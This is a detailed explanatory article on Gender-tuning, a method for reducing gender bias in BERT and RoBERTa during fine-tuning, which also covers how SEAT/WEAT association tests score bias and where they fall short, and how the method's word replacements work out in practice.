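# Reducing gender bias in BERT and RoBERTa by perturbing gender words during fine-tuning

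## Gender bias in BERT and RoBERTa, and the idea of removing it during fine-tuning

BERT (Google, 2018) and RoBERTa (Facebook AI, 2019) are language models that turn text into vectors, lists of numbers that a much smaller program can use to sort the text into categories. Both models learned from books and encyclopaedia articles, and RoBERTa also learned from a large amount of web text. From this text they picked up associations between gender and social roles, such as "engineer" being closer to "he" and "nurse" closer to "she". *Gender-tuning* (Ghanbarzadeh, Huang and colleagues, 2023) proposes weakening such associations while the model learns a practical task, by changing the gender words in that task's training sentences.

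### How an encoder learns from hidden words

BERT and RoBERTa are encoders. An encoder splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector. Each layer then recomputes every token's vector using all the other tokens, both before and after it. By the last layer, "bank" has different vectors in sentences about rivers and loans. Most chatbots use decoders, a related design in which each token's vector depends only on the tokens before it, which suits writing new text.

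A classifier needs one vector for the whole sentence. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, put a special marker in front of every input and used the final vector at that position, a common choice of sentence embedding. They warned in a footnote that this vector does not represent the sentence meaningfully until the model is fine-tuned, which matters when a bias test compares such vectors.

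Most of an encoder's training consists of a fill-in-the-blank exercise called masked language modelling. Take the sentence "The nurse said she would be back soon" and hide the word "she". From the remaining words the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, about 30,000 of them for BERT. With invented numbers, it might give "she" 0.75, "he" 0.20, "they" 0.04 and everything else together 0.01. Real distributions can be much flatter. On the model's documentation page, Hugging Face's *bert base cased*, the first completion listed for "The man worked as a" is "lawyer", with a probability just under 0.05. (Hugging Face is a platform for sharing models and datasets.)

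Cross-entropy loss measures how far such a prediction fell short. For one hidden word it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that really stood there:

loss = −ln p(correct word)

In the example, the loss is −ln 0.75, or 0.29. If the hidden word had been "he", the loss would have been −ln 0.20, or 1.61. A probability of 1 gives a loss of zero, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. After each batch of sentences, the training program averages the losses and shifts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the average.

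This arithmetic explains a good part of the bias. Suppose that 80 of every 100 sentences like the one above have "she" and the other 20 have "he". A model that always gives "she" a probability of 0.8 and "he" a probability of 0.2 has an average loss of 0.50. A model that gives each word a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69. Training therefore pushes the model away from equal probabilities and towards the proportions in the text.

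Devlin and colleagues randomly selected 15% of the tokens for prediction. They replaced 80% of these with a mask marker and 10% with a random token (so that "my dog is hairy" might become "my dog is apple"), and left the other 10% unchanged. They used this mixture to reduce the mismatch between pre-training, where the mask marker is common, and ordinary fine-tuning, where it never appears.

BERT-base has 12 layers, vectors of 768 numbers and 110 million parameters. It was pre-trained on English Wikipedia and a collection of books, a total of 3.3 billion words or 16 gigabytes. In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) kept the architecture and changed the training. They dropped BERT's second training task (judging whether one passage follows another), chose a new set of tokens to hide each time a sentence was repeated, and expanded the text to over 160 gigabytes by adding news articles,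 stories and web pages that Reddit users had linked to. A larger vocabulary brings RoBERTa-base to roughly 125 million parameters.

These models are old and small by the standards of 2026, but people still use them. BERT-base had 90 million downloads from Hugging Face in March 2025 alone, according to *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025), though the number of users is surely far lower because downloads count machines fetching files. Weller, Ricci and colleagues also trained encoders and decoders on identical data and found the encoders better at classification and retrieval for their size. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals*, a survey from June 2026, calls encoders "still the right choice" for jobs with a bounded input and a label, a text span or a retrieval score as output. Work on the models' biases also continues. *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias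 in Transformer Attention Heads* (2026) looks for bias in individual components of BERT and of DistilBERT, a smaller variant.

### What fine-tuning changes, and the three tasks

Pre-training produces a general-purpose encoder. To turn it into a classifier, a developer adds one output layer on top of the sentence embedding and continues training on labelled examples. For a task with two labels, the new layer needs only 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights. The loss is still cross-entropy, but it is computed from the probability the model assigns to the correct label instead of the correct word.

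The new layer is small, but fine-tuning also adjusts all of the encoder's own parameters, so the same sentence gets a different vector afterwards. A bias measurement or correction worked out before fine-tuning is therefore based on an earlier version of the model and may not hold for the fine-tuned one.

The Gender-tuning experiments use three tasks from *GLUE*, a collection of nine English language-understanding tasks that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled to compare models.

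The SST-2 task is to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. One training example, "with his usual intelligence and subtlety", is labeled positive. The training set has 67,349 sentences, according to Hugging Face's *GLUE* dataset card. Film reviews often mention actors, actresses, heroes and heroines, so the effect of replacing gender words is easiest to picture in this task.

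CoLA is the task of classifying sentences as acceptable or unacceptable English, with 8,551 training sentences. For example, "What did Betsy paint a picture of?" is acceptable and "Maryann should leaving" is not (both reproduced in *Acceptability Judgements via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps*, 2022). All the sentences come from the linguistics literature, where authors write unacceptable examples to fail for one identifiable reason (*Neural Network Acceptability Judgments*, 2018), so changing a single word can change the label.

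Each QNLI example pairs a question with a sentence from Wikipedia, and the model must decide whether the sentence contains the answer. One example in the dataset card pairs "When did the third Digimon series begin?" with a sentence about that series' darker tone. The label is negative because the sentence gives no date. The current training set has 104,743 pairs. Ghanbarzadeh and colleagues give 108,000, which appears to be the size of an earlier release. Wang and colleagues replaced that release because models could solve it as an easier task than intended.

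GLUE scores SST-2 and QNLI by accuracy, and BERT-base reached 93.5% and 90.5% on them in the original BERT paper. It scores CoLA by the Matthews correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with zero for uninformed guessing. Papers usually multiply this correlation by 100, so BERT-base's 52.1 on CoLA, a respectable result for its time, is a correlation of 0.521, not 52.1% accuracy.

### Skewed associations and skewed decisions

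"Gender bias" covers two things in this literature. One is an association inside the encoder, where the vectors or the fill-in probabilities tie a role or trait to one gender. For *Is She Even Relevant?*, Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026) trained a Dutch BERT from scratch, found the direction in its vectors that best separates feminine from masculine words, and checked where the names of professions fall along it. The vector for "plumber" tended to stay on the male side even in the sentence "She is a plumber". In short sentences like this one, the pronoun often did not outweigh what the model had learned in pre-training. The test covers a single Dutch model and a few sentence patterns, so it does not measure bias in English BERT-base.

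An association score measures such a skew. The best-known one for encoders is the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), which compares how close gendered sentences are to sentences about topics such as career and family. Other scores use the fill-in probabilities directly. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) compares the pronouns that ALBERT, another BERT variant, predicts for a nurse and for a doctor in the same hospital sentence.

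Gender bias can also mean task-level bias, where the fine-tuned model makes different decisions, or more mistakes, depending on gender. This can happen in coreference resolution, which includes working out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The mechanic phoned the receptionist because she had finished the repair", for example, "she" is the mechanic. If a system picks the receptionist, a stereotype is the likely cause of the error. Klein and colleagues summarise two studies from 2018 in which coreference systems resolved pronouns in line with stereotypes more often than against them.

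Either kind can hurt someone. Suppose a job site uses no classifier and ranks CVs by how close their sentence embeddings are to that of an advertisement for a plumber. If the encoder places plumbing near masculine sentences, a CV that mentions captaining a women's football team may rank lower, and the applicant may never get a call. For the second kind, suppose an employer fine-tunes BERT on past hiring decisions and the resulting classifier rejects qualified women more often than men with the same record. Hossain, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models*, cite a loose precedent, an Amazon recruitment tool that prioritized word patterns over qualifications and so led to biased hiring. They have the case second-hand, and the tool predates BERT.

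A gender association in the encoder's vectors may not affect the model's decisions, because the output layer may give almost no weight to the part of the vector that carries gender. An encoder with no measurable association can still pick up a skew from the labelled examples, as it would from the hiring records above. A lower association score is therefore evidence about the vectors, and a separate test is needed to show that the decisions improved.

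### The cost of correcting an encoder

The obvious remedy is to pre-train the encoder again on balanced text, but this takes far more computing than fine-tuning. Liang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations*, called it "usually unfeasible" and described hundreds of machines running for several weeks. That estimate is too high for BERT-base, which Devlin and colleagues pre-trained in four days on 16 of Google's TPU chips. Fine-tuning, however, takes at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU, and a team that only wants to classify film reviews is unlikely to pay for a new encoder each time someone finds another bias in the old one.

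A variant that needs less computation continues the pre-training for a while on text with a better gender balance. Hossain and colleagues did this with BERT-base and cut their bias score, which is based on the fill-in probabilities of "he" and "she", from 1.27 to 0.08. This still requires an extra training stage and an extra dataset. Ghanbarzadeh and colleagues point to a 2020 version that took 100,000 additional training steps, compared with the million steps of BERT's original pre-training.

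Liang and colleagues' method, Sent-Debias, leaves the encoder unchanged and subtracts an estimated gender component from the sentence embeddings it produces. This avoids retraining, but fine-tuning changes all the parameters, so the encoder that needs correcting "changes from task to task". They therefore fine-tuned BERT separately on SST-2, CoLA and QNLI and applied the correction to each resulting model. Anyone using the method would have to repeat the correction for every new task. Correcting the encoder once, before any fine-tuning, seems to take less work, but the bias may return when the model learns its task.

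Gender-tuning aims to reduce bias during fine-tuning, without a separate step. Somayeh Ghanbarzadeh and Yan Huang of the University of North Texas developed it with Hamid Palangi, Radames Cruz Moreno and Hamed Khanpour of Microsoft Research, and published it in July 2023 in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The method masks the gender words in each training sentence, uses a masked language model to fill the gaps, and trains the classifier to give the altered sentence its original label. For example, the film-review fragment "with his usual intelligence and subtlety" becomes "with the usual intelligence and subtlety" and keeps its positive label. The training loss is a weighted sum of the cross-entropy on the masked gender words and the cross-entropy on the label. The only text the method needs is the task's own dataset and a list of gender words. Ghanbarzadeh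 and colleagues argue that this breaks the link between gender words and the words around them without hurting task performance. On BERT, they report lower average SEAT scores than two earlier correction methods, including Sent-Debias, and slightly higher task scores than ordinary fine-tuning.

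## How association tests score gender bias in a sentence encoder

SEAT, the measure behind Gender-tuning's bias results, extends the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), an older test for single words. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) introduced WEAT in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, and *Science* published the paper's final version in 2017. They modelled WEAT on the Implicit Association Test from psychology, in which people sort words as fast as they can. People are much quicker to label flowers pleasant and insects unpleasant than the reverse, and psychologists take the difference in speed as a sign of an association. WEAT uses the closeness of word vectors in place of reaction times.

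### The word-level test

WEAT needs four word sets: X and Y hold the target words, while A and B hold the attribute words. In the career/family test, X contains eight male names (John, Paul, Mike and so on) and Y contains eight female names (Amy, Joan, Lisa and so on). A contains career words such as "executive" and "salary", and B contains family words such as "home" and "wedding".

The test compares vectors by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Each target word w gets an association:

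s(w, A, B) = mean cosine of w with the words in A − mean cosine of w with the words in B

A positive value means that the name lies closer to the career words than to the family words. The effect size then compares the two sets of names:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

A positive d means that male names are more strongly associated with career than female names are. Zero means no measured association, and the maximum is 2.

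In an example with invented numbers, each target set has only two names. The male names have associations of 0.10 and 0.06, and the female names −0.02 and 0.02. The means are 0.08 and 0.00, so the difference is 0.08. WEAT and SEAT use the sample formula for the standard deviation of the four values, which divides by three and gives 0.052, so d is 1.55. The population formula divides by four and gives 0.045, which would make d 1.79.

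Both results are close to the maximum, although the cosines differ by less than 0.1. The effect size d measures the separation between the two sets relative to their spread, so a tiny difference in cosines can produce a large score. If all four associations were ten times smaller, d would be the same. Some papers do not divide by the spread. *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (2025) uses "SEAT" to mean the difference of means alone, which would be 0.08 here, so its scores are not comparable with effect sizes.

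A permutation test checks whether the separation could be due to chance in how the words are divided between the two sets. It pools the target words and splits them into two equal halves in every possible way. The p-value is the share of splits that give a difference at least as large as the real one. Four names allow six splits, and only the real one reaches the observed difference, so p is 1/6, or 0.17. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 or 0.01. The example therefore has a huge effect size but no statistical significance, a combination that *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) also warns about.

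Caliskan-Islam and colleagues tested GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors with one fixed vector per word, and found effect sizes of 1.81 for career/family, 1.06 for math/arts and 1.24 for science/arts, all in the stereotyped direction. A related score for 50 occupation words correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation in US labour statistics, so for fixed word vectors, this kind of measurement reflects real gender differences in employment.

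Ghanbarzadeh and colleagues print a formula with a different denominator. The standard formula divides by the standard deviation of the target words' associations with the two attribute sets, while theirs divides by the standard deviation of the attribute words' associations with the two target sets. The numerator is the same either way, so their formula is the usual effect size with targets and attributes swapped. The swap can change the size of a score but not its sign. Suppose that every name in the example has a cosine of 0.40 with every family word, and that each name has the same cosine with every career word. Each career word then has an association of 0.08 with the male names over the female ones, and each family word has an association of zero. The population standard deviation of these associations is 0.04, so d is 2.00 instead of 1.79. *Conceptor-Aided Debiasing of Large Language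 Models* (2022) prints the same denominator, so this may be a mistake that was copied from paper to paper while the code used the standard formula.

### From words to sentences

BERT's vector for a word depends on the sentence around it, so *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) puts each listed word into short templates that add as little meaning as possible. The name "Katie" yields sentences such as "This is Katie.", "Katie is here." and "The person's name is Katie.", and the attribute word "friend" yields sentences such as "This is a friend." The encoder turns each sentence into one vector, and the test applies the WEAT formulas to these vectors.

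With eight templates per name, eight names become 64 sentences. A computer can check all 12,870 equal splits of two sets of eight words, but two sets of 64 sentences have far too many splits to check. May and colleagues therefore draw 99,999 splits at random, so the smallest p-value they can observe is 0.00001. Their sentence tests reached significance more often than their word tests, even though the word tests tended to have larger effect sizes. This is probably partly because the permutation test treats eight sentences about Katie as eight separate items.

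Debiasing papers usually report six gender tests, which cover three topics (career/family, math/arts and science/arts), each once with given names and once with gender terms such as "brother" and "her". In the math and science tests, the topic words are the targets and the gendered words are the attributes. To get a single score, Liang and colleagues average the absolute values of the six effect sizes, as do Ghanbarzadeh and colleagues.

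### What the average conceals

Liang and colleagues' results for BERT-base show how much this average leaves out. The table gives their effect sizes before debiasing, first for the pre-trained model and then after ordinary fine-tuning on each of the three tasks. The second-to-last row gives the averages from *FairFil* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2021), which restated the same scores without their signs. The last row averages the scores with their signs.

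| Test | Pre-trained | After SST-2 | After CoLA | After QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, career/family | +0.477 | +0.036 | −0.009 | −0.261 |
| Terms, career/family | +0.108 | +0.010 | +0.199 | −0.155 |
| Terms, math/arts | +0.253 | −0.219 | +0.268 | −0.584 |
| Names, math/arts | +0.254 | +1.153 | +0.150 | −0.581 |
| Terms, science/arts | +0.399 | +0.103 | +0.425 | −0.087 |
| Names, science/arts | +0.636 | −0.222 | +0.032 | −0.521 |
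| Average of absolute values | 0.354 | 0.291 | 0.181 | 0.365 |
| Average with signs | +0.354 | +0.144 | +0.178 | −0.365 |

Fine-tuning BERT on QNLI reversed all six associations. Male names and terms were closer to career, math and science before fine-tuning, and female ones were closer afterwards. The average absolute score barely changed, from 0.354 to 0.365, because absolute values don't show the direction of an association. Training BERT to match questions with Wikipedia sentences seems unlikely to teach it the opposite of every stereotype. Fine-tuning probably rearranged the vectors for reasons unrelated to gender, which changed the test scores.

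The average in the SST-2 column fell to 0.291, but the math/arts test with names rose from 0.254 to 1.153 and makes up two thirds of the six tests' total. The other five tests average 0.118. Whether fine-tuning on film reviews made BERT more or less biased depends on whether one trusts the math/arts result.

Taking absolute values also stops noise from cancelling out. Randomly dividing 16 words into two sets of eight gives an effect size of zero on average, but its absolute value averages about 0.4. For two sets of 64 sentences, the absolute value averages about 0.14 if the sentences are treated as independent. An encoder with no gender association would therefore still average above zero, and it is risky to read much into the difference between averages of 0.2 and 0.1.

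The usual average does not account for this, because it includes tests whether or not they are significant. For example, *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (2021) reports a religion score of 0.492 for BERT. Two of the four tests in that average are significant, with effect sizes of 0.744 and 1.009, and the other two have effect sizes of −0.067 and −0.147. May and colleagues had cautioned strongly against using even the average of the significant effect sizes as an absolute measure of bias.

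### Significance, and the missing proof of absence

In *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings*, Yarrabelly, Damodaran and Su (2024) report p-values alongside Liang and colleagues' scores. Five of the six tests were significant at the 0.05 level for pre-trained BERT, but only one was significant after the Sent-Debias correction. Yarrabelly and colleagues conclude that SEAT is not an effective measure for BERT and cannot establish whether the correction reduced bias.

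This goes somewhat too far, since a successful correction ought to make significant associations disappear. But one of their p-values reveals another weakness. The career/family test with terms scored −0.434 after the correction, with a p-value of 0.997. The permutation test is one-sided and looks only for associations in the stereotyped direction. A p-value that close to 1 means that almost every random split gave a higher score than the real one, so the reverse association would be significant in a test that looked for it. (The column for their own method contains at least one misprint: it marks a score of −0.0189 as significant with a p-value of 0.04, but under this test a negative score cannot have a p-value below 0.5.)

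A score near zero is also weak evidence that an encoder is unbiased. SEAT, in May and colleagues' words, "can detect presence of bias, but not its absence". The lists cover a few dozen words, and an encoder may hold associations with other words or in longer sentences. Their control test with flowers and insects measures an association that hardly anyone doubts exists in English text, between flowers and pleasant things. GloVe scored 1.50 on it, but BERT-large scored only 0.22 on the word version, which was not significant, and 0.62 on the sentence version, which was. If the word version can miss such an obvious association, it may also miss gender associations in an encoder with a low gender score.

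The gender tests also give inconsistent results for similar stereotypes. The math/arts and science/arts tests cover nearly the same stereotype, with word lists of the same size. On the sentence versions, BERT-large had a p-value of 0.00001 for math/arts and 0.14 for science/arts. GPT, an early decoder, had the opposite pattern, with 0.89 and 0.0001. May and colleagues inferred that the words in a list do not form one coherent concept for the encoder, and that a result may not carry over to other words for the same idea. They also suspected that cosine similarity is a poor measure of similarity for recent encoders.

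The vectors of many language models lie in a narrow cone, a property called anisotropy, so even unrelated texts have high cosine similarity. To correct for this, *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) proposes whitening the vectors, or rescaling them so that they spread equally in all directions, before running the test. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) also advises taking WEAT results "with a grain of salt" because Ethayarajh and colleagues proved in 2019 that the test systematically overestimates bias.

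### Scores that move without any debiasing

Ordinary fine-tuning often lowered Liang and colleagues' scores, but they concluded that it "does not lead to consistent decreases" and cannot serve as a debiasing method. (For the math/arts test with terms, their text gives scores of 0.542 before fine-tuning and −0.033 after fine-tuning on SST-2, while their table gives 0.253 and −0.219.) Results on other datasets are also mixed. In *What Changed?* (2022), fine-tuning on Jigsaw, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, significantly lowered the score on the career/family test with names. Fine-tuning on RtGender, a collection of online responses to men and women, significantly raised it.

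Measured bias depends on the training method as well as the data. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (2026), an audit of embedding models for recruitment, used WEAT-style cosine tests, including one on real biographies. Fine-tuning by knowledge distillation, which trains one model to reproduce another's outputs, significantly increased measured bias on two benchmarks compared with the base model.

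A debiasing method applied during fine-tuning therefore needs to be compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same task. Ordinary fine-tuning on CoLA halves pre-trained BERT's score, so it would look like a debiasing method if pre-trained BERT were the baseline.

Even the score before debiasing varies between papers. Galea and Borg (2025), in *From Measurement to Mitigation*, report an average of 0.620 for BERT on the same six tests, while Liang and colleagues report 0.354. One possible reason is the choice of sentence vector. May and colleagues used the final vector at BERT's first position, whereas Liang and colleagues, according to *MABEL* (2022), first passed that vector through one more layer.

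Galea and Borg also show that two association scores can move in opposite directions. They trained BERT further on text that included copies of sentences with the gender words swapped. Its average SEAT score rose from 0.620 to 0.752, which suggests more bias. Its score on CrowS-Pairs, which measures how often a model prefers the more stereotyped of two sentences, fell from 60.5 to 55.6, closer to the neutral score of 50. They write in their discussion that both scores fell, but their table shows that the SEAT score rose. Their version of CrowS-Pairs covers nine kinds of bias, so some disagreement between the scores is unsurprising.

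SEAT scores also depend on the templates. *Mind Your Bias* (2022) repeated SEAT with a cleaned set of templates and somewhat different model versions. BERT scored 0.93 on the flowers and insects test, compared with 0.30 in the earlier results. Only this control test was significant for every language model compared.

The evidence on random seeds, the arbitrary starting values of a training run, comes from a measure of gender bias other than SEAT. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) describes copies of BERT that differ only in their pre-training seed. Their average scores on a test of gender bias in coreference were 0.45 ± 0.11. The spread would have been about ±0.05 if the pre-training seed made no difference, and the scores for two of the seeds differed by 0.203. SEAT may be more or less stable than this. Its permutation test doesn't measure variation between training runs, because it shuffles the words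 within one trained model. Liang and colleagues and Ghanbarzadeh and colleagues each report one number per test and model, with no range over repeated runs.

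## Which words are masked and what the model puts in their place

Gender-tuning checks each training sentence against lists of feminine and masculine words, then masks and refills the gender words it finds. The altered sentence replaces the original, so the training set doesn't grow. A sentence without a match goes straight to the classifier, as in ordinary fine-tuning. Gender-tuning repeats the masking in each of three epochs (passes through the training set), so the classifier can receive up to three versions of the same sentence.

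### The word lists

Both lists come from *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2018). Zhao and colleagues needed examples of words that should carry gender in order to train word vectors that confine gender to one number and keep it out of the others. They sorted words by their definitions in WordNet, an electronic dictionary, so "mother" and "waitress" are gender words, while "doctor" and "nurse" are neutral even if people use them mostly for one gender. Kaneko and Bollegala (2019) reused the lists in *Gender-preserving Debiasing for Pre-trained Word Embeddings* and give their size as 223 words each.

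Hugging Face's *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification* includes 222 word pairs that appear to be a copy of these lists. Many of the first hundred pairs that Hugging Face displays are predictable, such as his/her, actor/actress, king/queen and widower/widow. Others are animals (bull/cow), buildings (monastery/convent) and hormones (testosterone/estradiol). One pair is Cialis/Viagra, with Viagra listed as the feminine word. Odd pairings matter less here than in a method that swaps each word for its partner, because Gender-tuning uses the lists only to decide which words to mask.

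Leaving occupations off the lists suits the method, because the program has to keep "nurse" and vary "she" to weaken the link between them. *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (Qian, Ross and colleagues, 2022) avoids changing words such as "surgeon" and "pink" for the same reason.

The lack of given names is a bigger problem. None appear in those hundred pairs, and they don't obviously belong on a list of words with gender in their definitions. Qian and colleagues do change names, because earlier work found that this helps reduce associations between names and other words. In "John lost his keys", Gender-tuning would mask "his" and leave "John", so the model could easily restore "his". Three of the six SEAT gender tests use given names, so Gender-tuning can affect those scores only indirectly.

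The lists also cover only two genders, and Zhao and colleagues left other genders to future work. A sentence that refers to one person as "they" therefore goes to the classifier unchanged unless it contains another gender word. The method adds "they" to a sentence only when the model predicts it for a masked word.

A list lookup also ignores meaning. The Hugging Face list pairs "miss" with "sir" as a feminine word, so a simple lookup would mask the verb in "don't miss this film". It would also treat "host" in "a host of problems" as masculine. Ghanbarzadeh and colleagues describe no step that separates these uses from gendered ones. The lookup would also fail to match "goddesses" and "hair salon" in ordinary text, because the list spells them "godesses" and "hair_salon".

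Researchers also disagree about which words belong on such a list. Bartl and Leavy (2022), in *Inferring Gender*, exclude actor/actress because people now use "actor" for both men and women. Ghanbarzadeh and colleagues treat "actor" as masculine and use it in many of their examples. The list in *De-amplifying Bias from Differential Privacy in Language Model Fine-tuning* (2024) includes murderer/murderess.

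Bartl and Leavy object more generally that hand-made lists cover too few words, go out of date and depend on their compilers' judgement. They propose looking up each noun in three dictionaries and counting words such as "woman" and "man" in its definitions. This gave the right gender for 84% of a sample of nouns from Wikipedia. Ghanbarzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't address biases tied to words outside their list, and leave changes to the list for later work.

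### How the model fills the gaps

Ghanbarzadeh and colleagues show how two sentences changed over the three epochs. The table lists the words the model put in the two gaps of each sentence.

| | "[he] is at 22 a powerful [actor]" | "[she] beautifully chaperon the [girls] in the kitchen" |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch 1 | girl, unknown-word marker | lady, women |
| Epoch 2 | boy, actor | girl, boys |
| Epoch 3 | She, actress | he, men |

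The unknown-word marker is a vocabulary entry for text the model cannot otherwise represent. In the first epoch, the marker replaced "actor", and "girl" replaced "he", leaving the sentence barely grammatical. By the third epoch, the sentence was a clean feminine version of the original. The label did not change in any epoch.

When a sentence has several gaps, a masked language model normally computes the probabilities for each gap without taking into account what goes into the others. Another of the paper's examples is "certainly has a new career ahead of [him] if [he] so chooses". Suppose the model gives each gap a probability of 0.8 for the masculine pronoun and 0.2 for the feminine one. If the program draws each word at random according to these probabilities, the two pronouns will disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time, as in "ahead of her if he so chooses". If it always takes the most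 likely word, the pronouns will agree but always be masculine. Filling the gaps one after another would avoid most mismatches but would require an extra run of the model for each gap. The published example came out consistent, with "her" and "she".

Ghanbarzadeh and colleagues do not state whether their program picks the most likely word or draws one at random. The replacement words differ between epochs, but either method could cause this, because the model's parameters change during training and the most likely word can change with them.

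How the program picks the replacement matters because masking removes the difference between a stereotyped sentence and its opposite. "The nurse said she would be back soon" and "The nurse said he would be back soon" are identical once the pronoun is masked. Suppose the model gives "she" a probability of 0.75 and "he" 0.20, as in the first section's invented example, and the training set has 80 of these sentences with "she" and 20 with "he". If the program takes the most likely word, all 100 will have "she". If it draws at random using the model's probabilities, about 75 will have "she" and 20 "he", almost the same ratio as before.

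In this example, perturbation either strengthens the association or leaves it roughly unchanged. It weakens the association only if the model's own predictions are less skewed than the training set or favour neutral words. Ghanbarzadeh and colleagues recognised that the pre-trained model could pass on its own gender bias through the replacements, and they checked those replacements by hand.

### Five kinds of replacement

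For this check, Ghanbarzadeh and colleagues randomly selected 300 training sentences, 150 with feminine words and 150 with masculine words. They sorted the replacements into five types. The counts in the table were calculated from their percentages.

| Type | Share | Sentences | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 46% | 138 | "by men of marginal intelligence" → "by people of marginal intelligence" |
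| Identical | 29% | 87 | "Proves once again he hasn't lost" → no change |
| Opposite gender | 17% | 51 | "ahead of him if he so chooses" → "ahead of her if she so chooses" |
| Same gender | 7% | 21 | "this distinguished actor" → "this distinguished man" |
| Deleted | 1% | 3 | "oozing with creepy men" → "oozing with creepy" and the unknown-word marker |

The large share of neutral words is encouraging for the method, because it means that many real sentences turn out better than the nurse example suggests. In these sentences, "people", "they" or "the" fits the gap well. But the neutral category also includes replacements that change the meaning, such as "casting an image" for "casting an actress". Because "an" stayed in place, only a word beginning with a vowel sound would have been grammatical.

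A sentence with two gender words can receive two types of replacement, such as "girl" and the unknown-word marker above, and Ghanbarzadeh and colleagues do not explain how they counted such cases. They report that deletion occurred only in sentences with several masked tokens, but their example of deletion has just one marked gender word. The shares also depend on how "actor" is classified. If "actress" became "actor", Ghanbarzadeh and colleagues would presumably count a change to the opposite gender, while Bartl and Leavy would call the new word neutral.

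These shares give a rough estimate of how far the method can balance the data. Suppose they also hold for masculine words alone, and take 100 sentences with one masculine word each. Afterwards, 36 still have a masculine word (29 the same word and 7 a different one), 17 have a feminine word, 46 are neutral, and one has lost the word. The data then has far fewer gendered words, but masculine words still outnumber feminine ones by about two to one.

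A mixed dataset gets closer to balance. Qian and colleagues cite an estimate that 70% of the gendered sentences in Wikipedia refer to men. If the same shares apply to both genders, 70 masculine and 30 feminine sentences become about 30 masculine and 23 feminine ones, and the rest end up neutral or damaged. Among the sentences that still have a gender word, the masculine share falls from 70% to 57%.

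All this assumes that the model treats both genders alike, but Ghanbarzadeh and colleagues do not give separate shares for feminine and masculine words. For example, 40 of the 51 changes to the opposite gender could have gone from feminine to masculine and only 11 the other way, while the model kept the gender of equally many feminine and masculine sentences. A sample that started with 150 sentences of each kind would then have ended with 94 masculine and 65 feminine ones. That split is invented, but it fits the published totals, and a model trained on text that mentions men more often could well favor masculine words in this way. A breakdown by gender would have shown whether it did, with no extra work.

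Identical or same-gender words make up 36% of the replacements, and Ghanbarzadeh and colleagues concede that these probably follow the model's own biases. They rely on the joint loss, which combines the error on the hidden words with the error on the label, to keep the classifier from learning from them. Identical replacements mostly occurred in sentences with a single gender word, which is unsurprising because the model can then see every other word in the sentence.

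The check also used the pre-trained model, so at best it describes the replacements at the start of training. One part of the joint loss rewards the model for predicting the original word, so the share of identical replacements may rise from epoch to epoch, making later versions of the data less altered than the first. The two sentences in the epoch table don't show such a rise, but they are hardly typical, because none of their twelve replacements is neutral.

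Ghanbarzadeh and colleagues do not say which dataset the 300 sentences came from. All the examples they print look like film reviews, so the shares may be different for CoLA or QNLI.

### How much of the training data changes

The effect on a whole dataset depends on how many sentences contain a gender word. Ghanbarzadeh and colleagues don't report this, but figures from Qian and colleagues can serve as a rough substitute. They altered references to gender, race and age in the same tasks and counted the validation examples (labelled examples set aside for checking a model) that they changed for gender. The last column shows their figures multiplied by 71%, the share of replacements in the 300-sentence check that differed from the original word.

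| Task | Examples changed for gender by Qian and colleagues | Estimated share that Gender-tuning changes |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 9.9% | 7% |
| CoLA | 32.3% | 23% |
| QNLI | 18.4% | 13% |

These estimates could be too high or too low. Qian and colleagues' list includes names, which raises their figures, but they altered each example for only one of the three characteristics, which lowers them. The true share is probably smaller for SST-2, because much of its training set consists of fragments too short to contain a pronoun.

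Even so, well over 80% of the sentences in SST-2 and QNLI probably reach the classifier unchanged. For SST-2, 7% is about 4,700 training sentences. Any large drop in an association score after training on SST-2's film reviews would have to come from these sentences, from the extra training on masked words, or from shifts that ordinary fine-tuning also causes.

### When the old label no longer fits

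Keeping the original label assumes that the new words don't change the right answer. This is usually safe for film reviews, because a reviewer's opinion rarely depends on whether the film has an actor or an actress, and gender words seldom express praise or blame. Replacing words that do express praise or blame is riskier. *Improving the Reusability of Pre-trained Language Models in Real-world Applications* (Ghanbarzadeh, Palangi and colleagues, 2023) describes a related method called Mask-tuning, which hides random words. In one negative example, it changed "mumbles his way through the movie" to "cheer his way through the movie". The classifier judged the new version positive, which counted as an error although it was arguably right.

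Gender-tuning also produces some bad replacements, because the model may fill the gap with any word in its vocabulary. In one example, "the film affirms the power of the actress" became "the power of the trauma". In another, "He is an excellent actor" became "She is a wonderful murderer" and kept its positive label. (The change from "excellent" to "wonderful" is puzzling, since neither is a gender word and the method as described would not change them.) A replacement can also add a stereotype. "Angry black actor" became "angry black woman", which Ghanbarzadeh and colleagues recognise as a known gender and racial bias. Their remedy for all three is again the joint loss, which is large when the model fails to predict the original word. That may discourage similar replacements later, but the classifier has already trained on the bad sentence.

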